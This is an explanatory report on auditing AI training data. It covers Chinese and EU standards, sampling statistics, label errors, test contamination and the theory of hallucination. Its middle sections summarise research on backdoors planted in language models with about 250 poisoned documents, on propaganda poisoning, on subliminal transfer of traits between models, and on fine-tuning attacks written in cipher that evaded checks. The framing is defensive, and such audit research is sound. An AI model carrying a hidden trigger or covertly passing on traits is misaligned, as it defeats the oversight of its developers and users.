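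Permissions also change over time. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined 14,000 web domains behind common training datasets. Within about a year, website owners had barred AI developers' crawlers from more than 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and from more than 28% of the text in its most important and actively maintained sources. A developer may have collected a page lawfully before its owner restricted it, but an auditor can establish this only if the records include the collection date.

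Good provenance records also make it easier to remove falsehoods that a model has copied from its data. The developer can drop everything from an unreliable website at once instead of searching the whole collection for every wording of a myth.

### Scanning the content

Under the Chinese standard, a company draws a random sample from each proposed source before collecting from it, and another from the collected data. A source can be a website, a data supplier or an open dataset. If more than 5% of either sample is illegal or unhealthy, the company must reject the source. The company then filters all the remaining data, and the assessor tests the filtered data manually and with automated tools.

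For the machine test, the assessor can use classifiers (models trained to sort content into categories) and a library of at least 10,000 keywords that the company updates every week. The machine test has a higher pass mark than the manual one, and the standard gives no reason. Human readers probably catch prohibited content that keywords and classifiers miss, so the same data would tend to score higher on the machine test.

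The pass marks are based on the standard's list of 29 risks for training data, most of which concern prohibited content or infringements of other people's rights rather than accuracy. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion of state power and harming the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation and breach of privacy.

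One of the 29 risks is spreading "false and harmful information", so a dangerous health rumour could count against a dataset, but a wrong date for a treaty would not. The standard lists grossly inaccurate content as a risk only for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical or financial information, and it leaves this risk out of the main grounds for rejecting a source. A dataset for a general chatbot could therefore have a wrong date on every tenth page and still meet the 96% mark.

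Random samples are also a poor way to find rare but serious content. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, an audit of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material. Possessing such images is a crime, so Thiel could not look through a sample. Thiel instead started with entries that LAION's software had rated very likely unsafe and checked the images against digital fingerprints of known abuse material. Child-protection specialists helped verify the matches.

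Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, of which outside parties confirmed 1,008. Thiel considered this an undercount, partly because many images had already gone offline and the lists of known material are incomplete. About one in 1.8 million entries was suspected, so a check of 4,000 random images would almost certainly have found none.

A more recent audit shows that examining a small share of a huge dataset can expose a common fault. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined 0.1% of CommonPool, a public set of 12.8 billion captioned web images released in 2023. They found thousands of identity documents, including passports and credit cards, and more than 800 job applications that they could link to real people. CommonPool's creators had used software to blur faces, but the researchers estimated that it missed about 102 million.

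Standards bodies have started to formalise such measurements. *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI* (Markovic, 2026) reports that ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, has published 18 metrics of data quality. Tests of the metrics on real datasets revealed privacy risks and gender bias.

None of these audits measured what share of the factual statements in a dataset is true. To do that, an auditor would have to split a random sample of pages into claims, leave out opinions and fiction, and check each remaining claim against a reliable source. This is feasible for a few thousand claims and would give an estimate of the error rate. It would do little to clean the data, because errors outside the sample would remain.

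### Checking labels and annotators

Much training data includes judgements from human annotators, who may label an image as a cat, write an example answer to a question, or choose the better of two answers. The auditor needs the annotators' instructions, records of how they were trained and tested, and a sample of their work to recheck independently. Frequent disagreement between annotators on the same items suggests that the instructions are unclear or the task is too hard for them.

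The Chinese standard requires companies to train and test annotators before they start work and bars anyone from both labelling and reviewing in the same task. It distinguishes safety labels, which teach the model what to avoid, from functional labels, which teach it to do a task. A reviewer must approve every safety label. For functional labels, the company checks a sample from each batch by hand. It must relabel the whole batch if it finds inaccurate content and discard the batch if it finds prohibited content.

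This is the only part of the standard's data rules that deals directly with accuracy. For example, if annotators write answers to questions about medicines and a reviewer finds a wrong dose in one of them, the annotators have to redo the batch. But the standard sets no sample size for this check, and the assessor only examines the rules and the logs. A company could comply by sampling two answers per batch and finding both correct.

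Label errors are common even in datasets researchers use to evaluate models. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller examined the test portions of ten widely used datasets. Software flagged labels that a trained model rated improbable, and people then checked them. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. The average error rate across the ten datasets was at least 3.3%, and for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it was at least 6%. This method takes much less work than checking every label by hand, but it only finds errors in labels the model rated improbable.

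### Measuring coverage and duplication

An auditor measures coverage by counting how much of the data deals with each language, period, region or subject that matters for the model's intended use, and comparing the counts with what users are likely to ask. A shortage shows where the model will have little data to learn from, though it does not mean that the existing data is wrong. The Chinese standard requires several sources for each language and type of data, and a "reasonable" balance of domestic and foreign sources, but it sets no minimum amount.

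Simple counts can mislead, because a dataset may contain less of a language than its labels suggest. For *Quality at a Glance* (2022), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues recruited volunteers to read samples, typically of 100 lines, from 205 language-specific collections in five major web datasets and mark whether each line was a proper sentence in the right language. At least 15 collections contained no usable text, and in many others less than half of the sentences were acceptable. Some collections were labelled with the wrong language. The problems were worst in languages with little text online, and even people who did not speak a language could spot many of the problems.

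Some developers responded by auditing their data before release. *MADLAD-400* (Kudugunta, Caswell and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google dataset whose team inspected samples in 498 languages and dropped 79 of the languages. The team found garbled text and text in the wrong language, but did not check whether the sentences were true.

Filters can also reduce a dataset's coverage. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the pages filtered out of C4. The dataset's creators had removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. This disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, such as non-obscene pages that discussed sexual orientation. An auditor who sees only the final dataset will not notice such a gap, so a sample of the discarded pages is worth requesting.

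Duplication matters because repeated text has more influence in training, and models are more likely to reproduce it word for word. An auditor can detect exact copies by comparing document fingerprints, and near-copies by counting the short runs of words two documents share. *What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) describes tools for counting and searching text and reports 16 analyses of ten datasets totaling more than 35 terabytes. About half of the documents in two of them, RedPajama and the English part of LAION, were duplicates. If several copies of one mistaken article survive in a dataset, the mistake will look independently confirmed to anyone counting articles.

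### Looking for leaked test questions

Developers measure a model's performance with test questions. If the training data contained those questions and their answers, a problem called contamination, the model may score well by having memorised them, and the developer will underestimate how often it errs on new ones. To check for contamination, an auditor takes the questions from each test the developer plans to report and searches the training data for long runs of the same words. The auditor needs the full dataset because a random sample would miss most copies.

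Elazar and colleagues found copies of several well-known language tests in the datasets they examined, including the Winograd Schema Challenge and parts of the GLUE and SuperGLUE test collections. These tests are now too easy to be of much use for leading models, but the same search works for current tests. If an auditor finds copies, the developer can remove them from the dataset before training, or discard the affected questions from the test if training has finished.

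The Chinese data rules do not require a check for test questions in the training data. They aim to keep prohibited material out, and test questions are seldom prohibited. But this check is one of the most valuable steps in an audit meant to support claims about false statements, because a low hallucination rate means little if the model was trained on the answers.

### Recording findings and repairs

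The auditor's report needs to give enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. It lists the exact version of the data, how the auditor drew each sample, the criteria, the number of faults and the cases on which reviewers disagreed. For each fault, it records what the developer did, such as deleting a source, correcting a label or accepting the problem. After any repair, the auditor checks the new version, because a filter that removes one fault can create another.

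LAION withdrew its LAION-5B dataset after Thiel's report in December 2023. Eight months later, in August 2024, it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and Stanford. The new release did not change the copies developers had already downloaded or the models they had already trained. An audit report should therefore name the models trained on each version of a dataset.

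Under the Chinese standard, an assessor judges each group of checks compliant only if every required result is satisfactory. The draft companion standard also requires logs of data collection, cleaning and use, so that an assessor can trace the key operations. A single verdict is convenient for a regulator, but it doesn't show whether a dataset scored 96% or 99.9%. A published report with the counts would be more useful to companies that build products on the model.

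### How the audit differs between kinds of data

**Pretraining text** is too large for people to read, so an auditor has to rely on counts, searches and samples. Most of the evidence concerns sources and filters. When the full data are available, an auditor can also trace a model's output back to them. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes an answer from one of the Allen Institute for AI's open models and finds identical passages in its training data within seconds. If the answer contains a falsehood, the auditor can check whether the same words occur in the data. The tool works because the institute publishes its training data, which most leading developers do not do.

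**Post-training examples** are far fewer, and each one has more influence on how the model answers. An auditor can read a substantial sample and check the facts in the example answers one by one. The ratings also need checking, because if raters consistently preferred a confident wrong answer to an honest "I don't know", the dataset may teach the model to guess, even though nobody wrote a false sentence in it. Under the draft Chinese rules, fine-tuning data, which developers use to adapt a pretrained model, must meet all the requirements for pretraining data and extra ones for labelling.

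Some researchers want to automate these checks and run them during training. *MASCRDM* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a language model reviews each batch of fine-tuning examples for bias just before training. The system rewrites risky examples or reduces their influence, and keeps the rest of the batch. This makes records more important, because the text the trained model learned from may differ from the text on file. An auditor would need the rewritten examples.

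**Synthetic data** are examples written by another AI model. They have no original author to consult, and they may contain that model's hallucinations in plausible prose. The draft Chinese rules require developers to record which model and version produced each sample and when, and to check such data with particular care for prohibited content. If someone later discovers that a version was unreliable on drug interactions, for example, the developer can find every example it wrote on the subject. To check accuracy, an auditor would also want to compare the generated text with the original instructions and any source documents.

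**Documents that a product searches** fall outside the Chinese data rules, which cover only data that serve "directly as input for model training". An outdated page can cause a false answer as easily as bad training data can. If a company's help assistant searches a folder containing both the 2024 and 2026 returns policies, it may quote the wrong one. The auditor has to check dates, duplicates, withdrawn documents and access rights, and repeat the check whenever the collection changes. For a company's own documents, this is often the cheapest audit and the one most likely to prevent errors. For a product that searches the open web, the auditor can check only the product's rules for selecting pages.

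### The European standard for Article 10

The EU has no counterpart to the Chinese pass marks yet. *Standardised bias?* points out that Article 10 leaves standards bodies to determine what "appropriate" data governance means in practice. The European Commission has asked two of them, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on ten subjects, including the governance and quality of datasets. Once the EU's Official Journal cites such a standard, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

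*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines the draft on datasets, prEN 18284, as it stood in June 2025, when Davenport led the working group. The draft had chapters on governance, raw data, annotations, release, maintenance and use. The maintenance chapter also covered retiring old datasets, and the chapter on use covered the "semantic independence" of test data. That phrase suggests that a check for contamination would need to catch paraphrased questions as well as identical wording.

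The working group left out the part of Article 10 that permits providers to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Davenport explained that this is a permission, not a requirement, and that the committee lacked the knowledge to turn terms like "strictly necessary" into a standard.

According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft defines metrics and methods for assessing how representative, relevant, complete and correct a dataset is. Of these criteria, correctness matters most for false statements in the data. The final standard may compare data with the facts or only with their source, and that choice could settle in practice whether a faithfully copied myth counts as an error under Article 10.

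CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (October 2025) announced measures to speed up six delayed drafts, with the aim of finishing them in the last quarter of 2026. If a draft gets enough support in a public enquiry, the national members will skip the usual final vote, and their comments will be held over for the next edition. The law firm CMS notes that the six drafts include the work on datasets and bias, and that critics think the shortcut weakens the principle of consensus.

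The Commission decided to add its own assessment of each requested standard before the public enquiry. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. By February 2026 the working group had reviewed the dataset draft at a three-day workshop in Delft and planned to send it to the Commission by 15 June. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, still listed the standard as under development.

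The standard on quality management, EN 18286, has moved faster than the dataset draft. Its public enquiry closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour. CEN and CENELEC still adopted a version on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The dataset draft may go through a similar process. EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, so a provider that follows it still needs another way to show that its data are good enough.

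ISO/IEC 5259-4, an international standard on training-data quality, may fill part of the gap. Yicai's *中国牵头制定！这一国际标准成30余个欧洲国家重要技术参考* (2026), a report in the Chinese financial press, announced in November 2026 that European bodies had adopted the standard, which Chinese experts had led, and described it as an important reference for assessing compliance in more than 30 European countries. That may overstate its legal effect, because adoption as a European standard does not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2024) describes its subject as common organisational approaches to data quality, including the labelling of training data. A provider can use the standard to organise an audit, but would still have to decide how many errors to accept.

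The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (27 November 2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent. The dataset standard will be voluntary, but many providers will probably want to use it to show that they comply with Article 10, which starts to apply in December 2027. Drafts are confidential while committees work on them, which makes it harder for companies outside the committees to prepare.

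## What a dataset audit can miss

Under China's standard, assessors may read as few as 4,000 items of a developer's text. For a dataset of a billion documents, that is one in every 250,000. A sample of this size can measure a common fault accurately but reveals almost nothing about a rare one.

### What a sample of 4,000 shows

Suppose that 160 of the 4,000 sampled documents fail, a rate of 4% and the most that the standard allows. Another random sample would probably have given a slightly different rate. The standard error, which is the typical size of this sampling variation, is √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 4,000), or about 0.31 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4% to 4.6%. If assessors repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true rate. In a dataset of a billion documents,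 this interval corresponds to between 34 million and 46 million bad ones.

The size of the collection barely matters here. A sample of 4,000 from a million documents would give almost the same interval.

The Chinese pass mark is not adjusted for this margin. If the true failure rate were 4.5%, about 7% of samples would still pass, and a developer that could draw a new sample after each failed attempt would have a roughly even chance of passing within ten attempts. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 4%, assessors would have to lower the limit from 160 failures to about 140.

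Now suppose that none of the 4,000 documents fail. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^4000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives the general formula, which for this sample is 1 − 0.05^(1/4000), or about 0.075%. A sample with no failures is therefore compatible with about 750,000 bad documents in the billion.

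This bound is approximately three divided by the sample size. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use this "rule of three" to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial had.

The odds are much worse if the auditor is looking for a few particular documents. If 250 of the billion documents are dangerous, a sample of 4,000 has about a 0.1% chance of including at least one of them (4,000 × 250 ÷ 1,000,000,000). For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to sample about 12 million documents, which would take one person about a century of full-time work to read at one a minute.

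All these figures assume that the auditor draws each document independently. Picking 40 websites and reading 100 pages from each is easier, but pages on the same site tend to share authors and faults. If every page on a site is equally good or bad, the auditor learns no more from those 4,000 pages than from 40 drawn independently.

### The 250-document study

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities showed that a few hundred documents planted in training data can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the phrase made the model produce gibberish.

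The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times, for a total of 72 models.

With 100 planted documents the backdoor did not work reliably, but with 250 it worked at every model size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the planted text made up 0.00016% of their data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to attack.

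If an audit's pass mark is a percentage, 250 poisoned documents in a billion, or 0.000025%, are far too few to affect whether the dataset passes. Ordinary tests of the finished model could also miss the backdoor, because testers would have no reason to type the phrase that triggers it.

The study has important limits. Gibberish is easy to notice, unlike a plausible falsehood, and the models were small by current standards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, the phrase made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened this effect.

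*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) gives more reason to expect that post-training helps. In the paper's experiment, comments planted in public discussions favoured one of two rival entities, and base models shifted towards it. After training on example dialogues, the smallest model retained about 40% of the shift, but the two largest retained less than 15%. Even the largest had only 1.3 billion parameters.

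A set of 250 wrong pages will not always teach a model a falsehood, because other pages may contradict it. Probably few if any clean documents showed the model a different response to the backdoor phrase. Thousands of pages give the right date for a famous battle, but there may be none that contradict a false accusation against an obscure person, so an auditor has more reason to worry about the accusation.

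### Filters and false alarms

Software can scan all the documents that people have no time to read. China's machine check covers 10% of the data, or 100 million documents in this example, and would include 25 of the 250 on average. But the software might not recognise them, and even if it did, 25 failures in 100 million would leave the data well above the 98% pass mark.

A filter's usefulness depends on how rare its target is. The table shows what would happen if a developer ran a billion documents through a filter that catches 95% of bad documents and wrongly flags 1% of good ones.

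| | One document in 100,000 is bad | One document in 10 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad documents | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Bad documents the filter catches | 9,500 | 95 million |
| Bad documents it misses | 500 | 5 million |
| Good documents it flags | About 10 million | 9 million |
| Share of flagged documents that are bad | About 0.1% | About 91% |

When the fault is rare, only about one flagged document in a thousand is bad. The developer can have people review the 10 million flagged documents or delete them all unread. Either way, 500 unflagged bad documents remain, twice the number planted in the study. A stricter setting would flag fewer good documents but miss more bad ones.

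*DEMUN* (2026) reports the same pattern in a harmless search for pages of printed music among a library's scans. The software processed 4 million images and flagged about 100,000, of which about 1,500 contained music. It wrongly flagged only about 2.5% of the images without music, yet more than 98% of its flags were wrong. The search was still useful because music was about 40 times as common among the flagged images as in the whole collection.

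Misses are harder to count than false alarms, because nobody looks at what a filter lets through. The *DEMUN* researchers retrained their software and found that new versions missed 1% to 2% of the known music pages, but that comparison cannot count pages that every version misses. Misses also add up across billions of images. The software that left many faces unblurred in CommonPool had found about 90% of faces when the dataset's creators tested it, according to Hong and colleagues.

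A filter also finds only what its developers built it to recognise. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) compared two ways of finding web pages about programming. A simple classifier found 25.2% of the pages on a human-checked list, while a system that sorted pages by subject found 96.5%. An auditor who saw only the simple classifier's output would greatly underestimate how much programming text the collection contained.

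A filter's test scores may not show that it rejects useful documents. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes how a language model's developers trained a small and a large classifier to select factual documents. Both scored about the same, but the small one had rejected documents that improved the model when the developers put them back. Running the large classifier on every document would have taken more than 200,000 hours of processor time, so the developers first narrowed the set with filters that needed less computation. This cut the computation by more than a factor of ten and kept about 95% of the relevant documents.

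Filtering whole documents is also difficult because harmful and harmless text often appear in the same document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a classifier that labelled 18% of documents as medical. Only about half of the text in those documents was medical, yet 77% of all documents contained some medical text. Deleting the flagged documents would remove a lot of unrelated material and still leave medical passages in the data.

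### Checking whether text is true

A program can find a banned word by searching the text, but it cannot determine from the text alone whether a treaty dates from 1648 or 1658, because either date looks normal in a sentence. To check the date, the program must use a reliable outside source and establish that the source is about the same treaty.

In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) tried the more modest task of finding facts in the English Wikipedia that contradict other facts in it. Their software flagged 44 of 700 randomly drawn facts, and people confirmed 23 of the 44 as contradictions. That is 3.3% of the sample, with a 99% confidence interval of 1.6% to 5.0%. The researchers treat this figure as a minimum because the software may have missed some contradictions.

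A contradiction shows that at least one statement is wrong, but not which one. An error that appears only once, or that every page repeats, produces no contradiction. Many of the contradictions were small. More than half involved numbers, and in 42% of those the numbers, often years, differed by one.

The best automatic system scored 75.1% on a measure where guessing scores 50% and perfect separation of contradictory from consistent facts scores 100%. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still need evidence, which takes a lot of work to gather. People who judged a fact consistent had first looked at an average of 21 passages.

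A dataset can also contain too many claims to count easily. Semnani and colleagues split 10,000 passages of up to 320 characters into 89,300 separate facts. At that rate, if each of a billion documents contained ten such passages, an auditor would have about 90 billion facts to check.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data in which even a perfect reader would see nothing wrong. They called this subliminal learning.

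In the basic experiment, researchers instruct a model, the "teacher", to love owls and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They throw away any answer that contains anything but numbers. They train a copy of the original model, the "student", on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names the owl much more often than it did before the training.

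The size of the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained students on the same 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student named the cat 3% of the time when they adjusted all of its parameters, but 87% of the time when they froze those parameters and trained only a very small add-on, a common way to save computing power. An auditor who approved the lists after a trial with the first method would have missed the much larger effect under the second.

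Feng and colleagues showed that students without such an add-on, called a LoRA adapter, also acquire the preference if they train on enough data, in this case 500,000 lists. This corrected *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which had concluded that the effect was a by-product of the adapters.

Other limits have held up better:

- **The models usually have to match.** Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain that different models represent the same concept differently, so a trace that means "owl" in one means little in another. Feng and colleagues did find some transfer between different base models, but it was weak.
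- **Some traits do not transfer.** Blank and colleagues could not pass on a preference for raccoons or frogs, for example. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, found that the basic method worked in only one of four models and failed for more complex ideas, such as "AI is superior to humans".
- **The setting matters.** Nief and colleagues trained a student with a standard opening instruction. It mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers when that instruction was present, but in only about 13% when they removed it, not far above the original 9%.

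Traits can also pass from one model to another through ratings. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave one model a favourite animal, then had it score lists of numbers or invented words written by a second model, the student. The student's preference moved measurably towards that animal in 17 of 48 settings. The shifts were small, and the researchers detected none when the two models came from different families. The student received only its own writing and a score, so reading the text would not have helped an auditor detect the preference.

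Most of this work concerns favourite animals and similar preferences. It does not show that a model's habit of inventing facts can spread in the same way, and Feng and colleagues leave open which complex behaviours can. For now, the main lesson is that an auditor cannot clear synthetic data just by reading them and checking the records of how they were made. The auditor also needs to know which model will learn from them and how.

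### Where audits do better

Many serious faults are common, and random samples are very good at finding common faults. If one document in a hundred is garbled, a sample of 4,000 will contain about 40 garbled documents. If only one in a thousand is garbled, the sample still has a 98% chance of including at least one. A broken filter, a mislabelled language or a badly converted archive usually affects far more than one document in a thousand.

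Rarer faults are easier to find by sampling where they are likely to be. Suppose all 250 planted documents sit on one website with 5,000 pages. An auditor who reads 100 random pages from that site has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one, compared with 0.1% for an auditor who reads 4,000 random pages from the whole collection. Even without knowing the site in advance, an auditor with good enough provenance records can pick out likely candidates, such as sites that anyone can edit or that have suddenly grown.

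Provenance checks also target the hardest part of an attack. Anthropic argues that attackers find it harder to get documents into a developer's dataset than to write enough of them. The defender also has the advantage of inspecting both the data and the trained model after the attacker has committed to a set of documents. If someone discovers a suspicious phrase, the developer can search the entire dataset for it.

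Checking a dataset against lists of known abuse material, as Thiel did with LAION-5B, also helps. In October 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection announced that it had found abuse images in NudeNet, a dataset that researchers use to build software for detecting nudity. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reports more than 120 images of identified or known victims among more than 700,000 images. A random sample of 4,000 images would have had only about an even chance of including one of them.

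Targeting works for factual errors as well. Semnani and colleagues used software to pick out Wikipedia facts that looked likely to conflict with others, and 34.7% of the facts in their final set did conflict, about ten times the rate in their random sample. The higher figure doesn't estimate the rate across Wikipedia, because they chose the facts for looking suspicious. An auditor therefore needs a random sample to estimate how common errors are and a targeted one to find as many as possible.

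Examining the model can catch some problems that a dataset audit misses. China's standard, in CSET's translation, requires companies to check their data and regularly inspect their models for backdoors. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, 2025) tested an AI auditor that had access to the data customers had used to fine-tune a model, and to the model before and after fine-tuning. The auditor detected 56.2% of harmful fine-tuning while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless cases, and it caught some attacks written in cipher that had evaded checks of the data. But as with filters, false alarms can outnumber real detections when attacks are rare. If 10 of 10,000 customers were malicious, the auditor would catch about six of them and wrongly flag about 100 others.

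## Why models trained on accurate data still make false statements

The case for auditing data to reduce hallucinations is a short argument:

1. Models make false statements because their training data contain false statements.
2. An audit can find the false statements in the data, and the developer can then remove them.
3. So audits reduce the number of false statements that models make.

Audits find common faults much more reliably than rare ones, which weakens the argument. A more serious problem for its opening claim is that models make false statements that appear nowhere in their training data, even when all of the data are true. They also copy errors, and Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which models repeated misconceptions and conspiracy theories from their data.

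A model's design can cause errors even when its training data is accurate. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, chose each word by looking only at the two words before it. If one is trained on the correct sentences "She lost it and was completely out of her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of his mind", the model will get the last pronoun wrong half the time, because the two words before it are "out of" in both sentences. A similar problem probably explains why DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The model received the word in chunks (D, EEP, SEE, K) instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and counts correctly.

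Better models can fix errors like these. Facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, such as a stranger's birthday, are a harder problem.

### From judging statements to making them

Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that base models should get a certain share of such facts wrong even if their training data are perfect. Kalai and colleagues later showed more generally that a base model that would be bad at judging whether a given statement is true must also make errors when it writes, and they derived the earlier result from this one.

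Suppose an examiner tests how well a base model's probabilities separate true statements from false ones, using equal numbers of each. The examiner draws the true statements from the same source as the training text and the false ones at random from all the plausible errors. A statement counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. For one person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates (ignoring leap years), so the cutoff is 1/364. A model with no information about the person gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the cutoff, so the examiner counts every date as rejected, including the right one.

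Both kinds of misjudgement lead to false output:

- **Accepting a false statement.** The model gives this statement a probability above the cutoff, so it will produce it at least that often. If it accepts a tenth of all the possible errors, at least a tenth of its output is false.
- **Rejecting a true statement.** The model gives this statement less probability than it deserves, and the remainder has to go to other statements. If the model is calibrated, the remainder can't go to statements above the cutoff. It goes to those below, and nearly all of them are false.

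Half of the examiner's statements are true and half are false, so a model that accepts a tenth of the false ones misjudges only a twentieth of all the statements, even though a tenth of its output is false. This is why, under the rule, the base model's error rate is at least twice its misjudgement rate, minus two corrections. The first is the number of valid answers divided by the number of wrong ones, which is small for birthdays. The second, δ, accounts for miscalibration.

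A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. The proof requires only a weaker form of calibration, measured by δ. This is the difference between the total share of the model's output made up of statements above the cutoff and those statements' total share of the training text.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave these statements too much total probability, scaling down their probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text, and training would normally make that adjustment. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account. The base model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after post-training.

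### Facts that appear once

Kalai and Vempala distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic ones. A model can learn the rule for comparing numbers such as 572 and 120,523 and apply it to numbers it has never seen. No rule gives a person's birthday, so the model has to learn it from the training data.

The singleton rate is the number of arbitrary facts that appear exactly once in a dataset, divided by the number of examples. Suppose a dataset mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's six times, Marie Curie's twice, and two strangers' once each. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%, although the strangers are half of the people mentioned.

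This number also estimates the probability that the next birthday mentioned will belong to someone new. We can see why by removing one of the ten mentions and treating it as the next one. The person is missing from the remaining nine only if they were mentioned just once, which is true of two mentions in ten. The codebreaker Alan Turing devised this way of estimating the probability of things not yet seen, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953.

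For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues prove that the following holds with at least 99% probability, whatever method the developer uses to train the model:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- **err** is the base model's error rate, the share of its answers that are wrong when questions come up as often as they do in the training data.
- **sr** is the singleton rate. It leaves out examples in which the answer is "I don't know".
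- **min|E|** is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any of the questions.
- **N** is the number of training examples of this kind, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
- **δ** is the miscalibration described above.

A dataset might have 100 million mentions of birthdays and a singleton rate of 20%. Each birthday has 364 possible wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.5 percentage points. The natural logarithm of 100 million is about 18.4, which makes the third term 145.5/10,000, or about 1.5 points. The base model must therefore get at least 18% of birthdays wrong, minus any miscalibration. Kalai and colleagues also show that a calibrated model with an error rate of about 20% is possible, so the bound is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

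The bound is informative only for large datasets. With a million mentions and the same singleton rate, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%. With 10,000 mentions, it is below zero, so it is of no use to an auditor.

Collecting more text does not necessarily lower the singleton rate, the share of items that appear only once, because a larger collection also contains more obscure people. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data this rate stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

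"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) found no statistical reason for a model to invent facts that appear many times in its training data. Titles of research articles usually recur in reference lists, indexes and their authors' web pages, yet models are notorious for inventing them. The singleton rate, which is the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, does not explain those errors, so they must have another cause.

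### Testing the singleton rate

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the theory in models whose training data they controlled completely. They first trained very simple models, which choose each word based on the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied how often each statement was repeated. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements in the output rose from about 0% to about 50%. This share stayed below the singleton rate because miscalibration also rose, which the bound allows for.

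Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four language models on 10,000 invented biographies and tried to reduce hallucinations by deliberately miscalibrating the models. In one experiment, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times each during the last third of training. The smallest model, T5-Small, made about 40% fewer false statements when it wrote freely, and its accuracy on direct questions did not fall.

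The results for other models were less encouraging. Repetition late in training also helped the larger T5 model, but it made two versions of GPT-2 hallucinate more. Those two improved by 8% to 10% when the repetition came at the start. Repeating examples at both stages helped none of the four models. GPT-2's design is closer to that of current chatbots than T5's, so the 40% figure is a poor estimate of what repetition would achieve in a commercial product. The main finding, that facts seen only once are associated with more hallucination, is better supported, although the paper's reviewers at the journal were Kalai and Vempala themselves.

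### Is hallucination inevitable?

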